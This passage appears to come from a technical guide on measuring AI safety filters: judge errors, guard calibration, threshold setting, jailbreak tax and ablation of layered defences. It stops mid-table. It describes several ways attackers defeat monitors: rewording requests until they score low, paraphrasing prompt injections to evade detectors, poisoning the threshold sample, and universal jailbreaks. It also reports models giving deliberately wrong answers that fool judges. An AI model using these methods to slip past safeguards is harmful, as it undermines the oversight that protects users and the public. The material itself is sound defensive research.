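A measured rate of zero needs the same care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge that misses most failures can report a rate of 0%, and that nobody can then bound the true rate without human labels. The paper studied agents that handle transactions and were not under attack, but the same arithmetic applies here. If a judge counts no successes in 1,000 independent tries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate at which it counts successes. If the judge's TPR is 0.2, the bound on the true rate is five times as high, at 1.5%, and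 if the TPR is unknown, the true rate can't be bounded.

Judge errors distort comparisons between systems even more easily. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers break exactly half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The judge therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's answers, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. It makes the same number of mistakes on both, but more of its mistakes on the second are failed attacks counted as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for harmful content, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

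Correcting both systems with one shared pair of error rates can make the comparison worse. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked other models' exam answers. In biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Sharing a calibration in that subject could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared conclusive.

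### Calibrating a judge

To calibrate a judge, a tester samples answers from the test and has qualified people label them without knowing the judge's verdict or which system and defence produced each answer. Two people label some of the same answers so the tester can see how far to trust the labels. The tester then estimates the judge's true and false positive rates separately for each system and type of attack.

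Timm and colleagues describe such a calibration in unusual detail. Their judge is a small OpenAI model that scores each answer for compliance, relevance and the rubric, and counts a success only if all three scores are high enough. Five of their red-teamers labelled 600 answers, and a second person labelled 120 of those. The usual measure of agreement between labellers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

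where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two people who agree on 90% of cases, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.80. That is also the kappa that Timm and colleagues measured.

The judge disagreed with the human label on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those answers without seeing the earlier verdicts and reversed 18 of the human labels. Measured against the revised labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed 11% of real successes in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. It counted failed attacks as successes most often in chemistry, at 7.6%. For GPT-5.5, it counted two successes in 100 answers, both incorrectly.

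The review could only make the judge look better, because nobody relabelled the 516 answers where the judge and the human had agreed. Some of those labels were probably wrong too, and relabelling a random sample would have shown roughly how many.

How the answers were sampled matters more. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that often gave in, the researchers chose about equal numbers of answers that the judge had and had not counted as successes. Of the 206 it had not counted, 58 (28%) were real successes. If the judge counted 20% of answers in the full test, rather than about half as in the sample, it would count 200 out of 1,000. About 194 of those would be real successes, and it would miss about 225 more among the other 800. It would therefore miss 54% of the real successes, more than twice the published figure. A tester who samples by verdict has to weight the results by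 how common each verdict was in the full test.

A high miss rate can also make a test undercount universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. One that actually works on 90% would score about 69% under their published error rates, so it wouldn't count.

Other judges overcount successful attacks instead. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, annotators labelled 500 answers blind and found that the judge had counted 43 failed attacks as successes and missed three real successes. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. You can't tell from the general design of these two judges that one would mostly undercount successes and the other overcount them.

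*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state at least whether they validated an automatic grader and, if so, whether they compared it with human experts or another grader. If they used experts, the report should give their number and qualifications, and for full credit it should say how well the grader agreed with them. Timm and colleagues' labellers were experienced attackers who were not experts in chemistry or biology, so they could judge whether an answer was specific but not whether it would work.

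### Judges under attack

Attacks can produce garbled or oddly formatted answers that differ from the ones developers used to validate the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels to test four judges on four open models' answers to plain requests and several kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

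Mu found that the same classifier was right 88.3% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from which answers were judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only answers that a fifth judge, a version of StrongReject, had already counted as successes. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy for any judge to classify, and kept the failed attacks that at least one judge had mistaken for successes. The study also found that when several judges make this mistake on an answer, the next one tends to make it too. The "coin flip" result therefore applies to hard cases, and a judge would be more accurate over a whole test.

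Hard cases still inflate success rates. Of the answers the fifth judge counted as successes, people found 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports a smaller overestimate, with GPT-4-based grading overstating attack success by 27% on average.

False successes build up when an attacker makes many attempts and the test counts any one success. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfectly safe system has a best-of-$K$ rate of

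$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^K$$

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 3% and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success. Real errors cluster on certain requests, so the effect is usually smaller, but it can still change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on mass sampling had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. The correction multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. This ignores real successes that the judge missed, so the corrected figures are rough. The paper recommends collecting several counted successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

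*Escaping Alignment* (2026) checked two judges on 4 million answers from a small Qwen model, produced by attacking each request 10,000 times. Granite had a precision of 14% and caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one of the judges had found. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 79% but caught only 30% of those answers. On the 20 hardest requests, people examined 97 answers that only Granite had judged harmful and found that two were, so an attacker's apparent progress on those requests was almost entirely judge error.

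Even the 85% is flattering, because it leaves out harmful answers that both judges missed. People found three of those among 96 answers that neither judge had counted. If the 96 were typical, the two judges together missed more than 100,000 harmful answers and found about 30,000. (The sample is small, and the study counts partial or degraded harmful content.)

Adding more judges doesn't reliably correct judging errors. When both judges in *Escaping Alignment* counted an answer as harmful, it was harmful 88% of the time, but requiring both to agree missed many more harmful answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request and still wrong. Moving a judge's threshold didn't help much either. For one judge and model, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing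 would give 0.5. The lowest figure came from an attack that used a judge's scores to guide its search. Such an attack can succeed by finding answers that judges wrongly count as harmful, so its final success rate needs a check by people, or at least by a judge not used in the search.

### How good the answers are after a jailbreak

Even when a system complies, the attack may have made its answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. To measure it, they put harmless questions with known answers through the same attack and compare the model's accuracy with and without it:

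$$\text{relative loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}$$

Harmless questions make the marking objective, and nobody has to produce dangerous answers.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that two attacks greatly lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond. Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, came to a very different conclusion. Across 28 attacks and five sets of science questions, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%. The table compares the two papers' results on GPQA Diamond.

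| Model | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Cunningham and colleagues, milder attack | 74.2% | 49% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | Cunningham and colleagues, harsher attack | 74.2% | 32.3% | 56% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Average of 28 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 28 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Opus 4.5 | Average of 28 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
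| Opus 4.6 | Average of 28 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | Average of 28 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4 are equally accurate without an attack, but Sonnet 4.5 lost 24% on average under attack, less than Opus 4 lost under either attack. So part of the disagreement comes from the attacks and how the researchers ran them. Cunningham and colleagues chose two elaborate attacks that disguised both the request and the answer, while the 28 attacks include much simpler ones. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

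The rest comes from the models. Much of the loss occurs because a model has to decode a disguised question before it can answer, and stronger models can decode disguises that weaker ones can't. Extra thinking also reduces the loss, from 17% to 6% on Opus 4.6. On all five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 under attack still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack.

An attacker also wouldn't get the average result of the 28 attacks. Most of them don't get past Anthropic's current filters, and the attacker can choose whichever of the rest reduces the model's accuracy least. The strongest automated attack got past the filters on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

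Attacks still reduce performance on some tasks. On questions about planning laboratory cloning work, the same model's score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as an agent, nine attacks lowered its score by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues caution that they adapted the attacks crudely, so a skilled attacker might see a smaller drop.

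All of these figures assume that a model loses as much performance on harmful questions as on harmless ones. This assumption could be wrong in a way that favours the defender, because models may lose more on harmful questions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites 2025 work by Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong, and that these answers fool automatic judges. A model that did this would keep its full score on a science test under attack while giving the attacker nothing useful, and only an expert reading the harmful answers would notice.

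## Calibrating the filters' scores and thresholds

Many filters score text before classifying it. A guard model's score is typically its estimate of the probability that a request or answer is harmful, and the wrapper blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold. Developers use "calibration" to mean either making the guard's stated confidence match how often it is right or choosing the threshold.

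Calibrating a filter's scores and setting its threshold are separate tasks. Suppose a developer squares every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. If the scores were good probabilities before, they no longer are. But their order hasn't changed, so a developer who blocks the highest-scoring 0.1% of traffic still blocks the same exchanges.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure for the first job is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability the guard gives to its own verdict, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

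$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 10 points too confident | 5 points |
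| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | none | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points too cautious | 3 points |

The ECE is 8%. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated guard would follow the diagonal. In this example, the 98% bin lies below the diagonal (overconfident) and the 60% bin lies above it (underconfident). The ECE adds up both gaps regardless of direction, so you need the diagram to see whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident.

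*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.126 to 0.368. Four dedicated guard models were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

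A filter with a low ECE can still perform poorly. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE of the six, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. It classified 68% of all items correctly. If it had stated 68% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, and it would have missed just as many harmful items.

A guard model can also rank texts better than another but be less well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guard models, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. But its ECE was 0.138, against 0.088 for the researchers' own guard, and it more often gave wrong answers with a stated confidence above 90%. Unlike most guards, the researchers' guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were harmful and if it were harmless, then compares the two.

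*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early study in this area, tested 9 guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Results also varied with the model whose answers the guard was checking. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, another open model. Some of that variation is noise, because each figure comes from only about 60 answers spread over 15 bins. With so few answers per bin, random scatter would give even a perfectly calibrated guard an ECE well above zero.

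### A guard that was right but unsure

One of their results looks contradictory. On a set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, which is very good, and an ECE of 34.9%, which is terrible. F1 combines misses and false positives in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false positives}}$$

Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident, so it would be natural to assume that WildGuard was overconfident here as well. The arithmetic rules that out as the main cause. With an F1 of 92.8%, misses and false positives together equal 15.5% of the number caught. They are therefore at most 0.155/1.155, or 13.4%, of all verdicts, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, because even a guard that is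 100% sure of everything overshoots its accuracy by exactly that share. So at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points came from *under*confidence. WildGuard classified most of the attacks correctly without being sure of it. (An appendix to the paper also puts the high ECE under attack down to uncertainty.)

The direction matters to anyone who sets a threshold. A wrapper with a threshold of 0.5 would block an attack that scores 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would let the attack through.

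### Correcting the confidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The developer takes the guard's raw score $z$ (the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful) and divides it by a constant $T$, the temperature, before turning it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. At $T = 2$, for example, 99% becomes 91%. The developer picks the value of $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples.

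In Hu's study, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never moves a score across 50% or changes the order of the scores, so no verdicts changed and OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful items.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains, probably because they fitted the temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others, whereas Hu fitted and tested on two halves of the same pool. On one test set, a temperature fitted on another dataset took Llama Guard 3 from 20.5% to 20.4%, while one fitted on 100 examples from the matching training set took it to 16.4%.

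*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of temperature scaling most clearly. The researchers tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples, 88% of them attacks. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average attack probability of about 1%. Temperature scaling raised that average to 29% and cut the ECE from 0.821 to 0.571, but the detector still missed every one of those attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Jev's developers trained it to give calibrated probabilities, yet it had an ECE of 0.541 on these examples and missed 65% of the attacks.

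Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples and, unlike temperature scaling, can reverse a guard's verdict. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, to measure its bias toward either verdict. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe and 0.5% of being unsafe. The correction divides each of the guard's two probabilities for a request by the corresponding figure for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a request gets a 2% probability of being unsafe. Then 0.02/0.005 is 4 and 0.98/0.995 is about 0.985, so the corrected probability of unsafe is 4/4.985, or 80%, and the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.

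Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on requests for five of the six guards they tested, all but WildGuard. On a set with only harmful requests, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but on one where 69% were harmless, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. The correction had pushed WildGuard towards calling everything unsafe, which gives a low ECE when every request is harmful. On responses, the method worsened the calibration of seven of nine guards.

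### Choosing the threshold

For the second job the scores don't have to be probabilities at all. The procedure goes like this:

1. Set a budget, the share of harmless traffic that the wrapper may block. Take 0.1%.
2. Collect a sample of harmless traffic like the traffic the product will get, and run the filter on it.
3. Sort the scores and put the threshold where 0.1% of them reach it. With 100,000 exchanges, that is the 100th-highest score.
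4. Check the false positive rate on a second harmless sample.
5. Run attacks against the filter at that threshold, and report the share it catches for each kind of attack.

The sample has to be large because the threshold depends only on the few highest scores. With 1,000 exchanges and a budget of 1%, it depends on the tenth-highest score, and the true false positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A budget of 0.1% needs 10,000 exchanges for the same relative precision. With 100,000 exchanges, the range for that budget narrows to 0.08–0.12%.

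The budget itself depends on what each error costs. Hu writes the expected cost per item as

$$R = (1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate} + \pi\lambda\times\text{miss rate}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items that are harmful and $\lambda$ is how many false positives one miss is worth. OLMo blocked 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B blocked 27.2% and missed 7.5%. If 5% of items are harmful and the two errors cost the same, OLMo's cost is 0.12 and Gemma's is 0.26. If a miss costs ten times as much, OLMo's cost is 0.36 and Gemma's is 0.30, so the better choice changes.

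Thresholds most often go wrong at step 2. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors, most of which read a model's activations, on four older open models. They set thresholds with a 5% budget on 200 tidy, curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. The table gives their results for a linear probe, a very simple classifier of activations. Detection is averaged over 12 families of published attacks.

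| Model | Real users' harmless prompts blocked, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, 5% budget on real users' prompts | Attacks caught, 1% budget on real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

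With only 200 prompts, chance could raise a 5% rate to about 9%, but not to these levels. The 95.4% for Llama 2 is a real detection rate, but the detector also blocked one harmless prompt in five. Once the threshold kept to the budget on real users' prompts, detection dropped by a quarter, and a 1% budget roughly halved the remaining rate. The 41.6% in the last column was the highest average that any of the activation-based detectors reached on any of the four models with a 1% budget.

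AUROC, a common summary of detector quality, doesn't show this because it doesn't involve a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For one family of attacks on Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% threshold. Nearly all of those attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent, which determine the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of attacks from the same family when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it blocked 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection for each attack family at a stated false positive rate.

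### Trials on live traffic

Anthropic's developers had access to live traffic, a better sample than any public one. Cunningham and colleagues first set thresholds so that their filters would refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. They then ran their final system as a shadow deployment, scoring real exchanges without blocking any, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of these exchanges.

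In this case the public sample overstated how often the system would refuse live traffic. Three earlier versions, all with thresholds set at the 0.1% level on WildChat, refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of live traffic. The highest rate is about twice the lowest even though their thresholds were set the same way, so a public dataset can't replace a trial on the product's own traffic.

The 0.1% setting makes sense only for a filter that can refuse. In the developers' two-stage designs, a fast, lightweight first filter screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, so a false positive in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user. For one of these designs, the developers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second filter,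 compared with 5.5% in the final system.

A shadow deployment measures how often a filter flags exchanges, which isn't quite the false positive rate, since some flags may be correct. Reviewers can estimate how many flags are correct by reading a sample of the flagged exchanges. They can't find the filter's misses by sampling the unflagged exchanges, because too few of those are harmful.

### Few flags are correct when attacks are rare

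Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 0.05% of the total and catches 95% of the harmful ones. The filter then flags 5,000 exchanges, of which 95 are harmful and 4,905 are harmless. About 98% of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it is an excellent filter with a false positive rate of 0.049%.

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would barely change the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could produce only 95 false positives, or about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges. If 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 16% of the flags would be correct. The share therefore depends heavily on how many attackers there are, which the developer doesn't control and usually doesn't know. With figures like these, a flag is a reasonable basis for stopping one answer, but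 not for closing the user's account.

The misses are even harder to study. Five harmful exchanges are left among almost 10 million unflagged ones. A team that reads 5,000 of those at random has a 0.25% chance of finding any, so it has to measure the detection rate by testing the filter with attacks.

A score also means something different when harmful exchanges are rare. If a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the items are harmful, a score of 99% means the odds are 99 to 1 that an exchange from that set is harmful. But if only one live exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99,999, and the same evidence raises them only to 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. A benchmark that is half harmful, like Hu's, can therefore show whether a guard is overconfident on that mix, but not how likely an exchange in a live product is to be harmful.

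The ECE has the opposite weakness on realistic traffic, because rare attacks hardly affect it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves that $m$ confidently missed attacks among $N$ inputs can add at most $m/N$ to the overall ECE. In one of the tests, which had 60 attacks hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents, that limit is 0.072. A version of Prompt Guard 2 had a seemingly good overall ECE of 0.062 there, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The second figure is the average distance between the score and 100%, so it measures poor detection as much as poor calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated detector wouldn't reach zero if some attacks were hard to recognise. In the example with 10 million exchanges, a filter could confidently miss all 100 attacks and add at most 0.00001 to its ECE.

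### Why attackers break calibration

A filter's calibration holds only for a particular population of exchanges. Among ordinary users' exchanges with a score of 1%, one in a hundred may be harmful. But an attacker can reword a harmful request until it scores 1%, so every exchange the attacker sends at that score is harmful. A correction fitted on ordinary traffic cannot account for this.

Biswas demonstrated this with a program that rewrites prompt injections in innocent-looking prose. Without access to the detectors' internals, the program raised their miss rate to nearly 100%. Even without the program, three detectors with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Their average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was at least 99%.

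That confidence is a problem for wrappers that send uncertain cases to a slower, better reviewer. Doing so helps with ordinary mistakes. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma was least confident, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. But if a filter gives an attack a score of 1%, the case doesn't count as uncertain, so the wrapper wouldn't send it to the reviewer. Lan and colleagues found that, to bring misses down to 1%, each of their detectors had to send more than 91% of all inputs to the reviewer, which was another language model. The combined system then also blocked at least 40% of the harmless inputs, because they had set the reviewer to be extremely strict.

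Conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the error rate below a chosen level, provided that future cases come from the same source as the examples. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks spread over several messages. It describes its method as quite robust, but the guarantee occasionally failed when the filter was calibrated on only 10 of the 13 attack strategies. The other three were just absent from the calibration examples, and nobody had designed them to beat the filter.

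The false positive budget is safer because it depends only on harmless traffic, so an attacker can disrupt it only by getting prompts into the sample. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this attack in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using a filter with a 1% budget and a stored sample of 1,000 harmless prompts. They replaced ten of those prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores, then set the threshold again. Those ten accounted for all the false positives the budget allowed, so the new threshold was above almost all the other scores. The filter then flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

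The same could happen with an unchecked sample of live traffic. In the example above, a budget of 0.05% allows 5,000 flags in 10 million exchanges. The 100 harmful exchanges could use up only 100 of those flags, but an attacker who sent 5,000 high-scoring requests during the sampling period could use up all of them.

### When to recalibrate

A change of model is the clearest reason to recalibrate. Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release or training stage without changing the probes or thresholds. They compared 18 combinations of update and dataset. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine, which were mostly changes from a raw model to its chat version. In the other nine, nearly all between versions that could already chat, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

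The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which users would notice quickly. The fall is more dangerous, because users are unlikely to complain when a filter blocks too little. It came with the move from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's 7B chat model, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 cases. The update had shifted the scores up or down without much changing their order, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have found nothing wrong. In a wider set of measurements, a check based on AUROC caught 2% of the harmful shifts. A better check runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates how many now reach the threshold. It caught 92% of the harmful shifts and raised a false alarm in about 10% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on the same prompts needs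 no new labels, and it brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average.

Probes are especially sensitive to a change of model because they read the model's activations. A guard model that reads only the user's request gives that request the same score as before, but one that checks answers now scores the new model's answers. Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen and Koala suggest that the guard model's calibration may not carry over to them.

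New users can also use up the budget, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, and the company then signs up some biology laboratories that make up 1% of traffic and have 5% of their exchanges flagged. The overall rate doubles to 0.1%. The laboratories' own rate is a hundred times the old average, so the developer should measure it separately before deciding whether to move the threshold for everyone.

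A stored sample can cause problems after the policy changes, because some prompts that were harmless under the old policy may violate the new one, and those probably have high scores. If they make up 1% of the sample, they have much the same effect as Shire and Kim's ten planted prompts. Someone therefore has to relabel the sample before reusing it, starting with the highest-scoring prompts.

The developer should also recalibrate after updating a filter to catch a new attack, and then rerun all the old attacks. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling an attack family that MTK had been missing on Llama 3, then recalibrated the threshold. Detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement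 lowered detection of that family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other eleven from 47.2% to 9.5%.

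## Testing layers separately and together

To find out what one layer of a wrapper contributes, a tester measures the system with and without that layer, keeping the model, the harmful requests, the judge and the attacker's budget the same. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. The attacks can differ between the two tests, because a real attacker would adapt to whichever layers are there.

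### Adding and removing one layer

In an invented example, an attacker gets 50 tries at each harmful request and starts over against each of four configurations. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

| | Without output filter | With output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without input filter | 40% | 12% |
| With input filter | 10% | 8% |

Adding the input filter to the bare model cuts the success rate by 30 percentage points, but removing it from the complete system raises the rate by only 4 points. The two numbers differ because the filters mostly stop the same attacks. If their failures were independent, the complete system would let through 3% of attacks (0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30). The 30-point figure is relevant to a developer who has no filters yet, and the 4-point figure to one who wants to drop the input filter to save money.

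A log of which layer blocked each request can't replace the ablation, because it records only the first layer to block a request, even if a later layer would have blocked nearly all the same requests.

Each extra layer doubles the number of configurations, so five layers produce 32. Most testers run only each layer alone, the complete system, and the complete system minus one layer at a time. With few layers, testers can run every combination. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests an agent with no runtime defence and with each of three defences, and runs all four versions with and without a reminder of the user's task after every batch of tool results. Each of these eight configurations gets five complete runs with the same model and the same attack.

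Two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless traffic may together block 0.2%, and some of the pair's extra detection then comes from being stricter. Testers should also reset the thresholds so that every configuration blocks the same share of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared single filters with pairs on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The best pair combined an activation probe with a small guard model. It beat a pair of guard models that used more compute and whose scores were more closely correlated. The researchers chose each pair's weighting on the same exchanges they used to report results, which slightly inflates the pairs' results, though equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

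### Replaying old attacks

Running fresh attacks on every configuration is expensive, especially with human attackers, so testers often replay old ones. This tends to make a new configuration look safer than it is. Suppose an old filter reliably caught one way of disguising attacks, so attackers switched to another. A new filter that catches the second disguise but misses the first will do very well on the replayed attacks, even though anyone who tries the first disguise will get through. The problem is worse if the developers trained the new filter on the old attacks.

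Anthropic's first study of its filters shows how much the interpretation depends on where the attacks came from. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a random 10% of the queries that red-teamers had sent to a prototype, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input and an output filter. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safety training. The success rates were:

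| Configuration | Attack success rate | As a share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% | 100% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% | 88% |
| The same, with input filter | 2% | 13% |
| The same, with both filters | 0.5% | 3% |

Sixteen percent is oddly low for a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so the answers no longer contained what the judge checked for. If so, most of the queries would have failed against any model. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each rate by 16%.

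The adjusted figures agree fairly well with the paper's other main test, which used 5,681 machine-generated attacks about chemical weapons. In that test, the researchers first removed the prompts that failed on a model without safety training. Of the rest, 86% succeeded against the safety-trained model, and an improved pair of filters cut this to 4.4%. The 86% is compatible with the 14% in the earlier test because the two percentages have different denominators.

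The replay probably also understates how vulnerable the partial configurations are. The red-teamers were attacking the complete prototype, and someone who faced only the input filter would not have bothered to disguise the answer. The true success rate for that configuration may be well above 2%, in which case the output filter blocks more attacks than the drop from 2% to 0.5% suggests. Fewer than 0.5% of the same queries succeeded against an improved version of the filters, but no red-teamer had targeted that version, and Sharma and colleagues warn that its result may not be fully representative.

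(The prototype bought its robustness with an enormous false positive rate. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version refused about 1.7%.)

A public trial soon showed that a fixed set of attacks can miss universal jailbreaks. In the machine-made test, no single way of altering the prompts had worked on all ten target questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a hint that the filters would stop such jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic put a model with filters of this kind online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Then four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had spent roughly 3,700 hours in total and had feedback from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

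### Four versions of Anthropic's filters

Cunningham and colleagues ran new human red teaming against each version of the successor system, published in January 2026. They asked participants for one jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight, judged by the 2025 study's half-as-detailed standard.

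| Version | Model it protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
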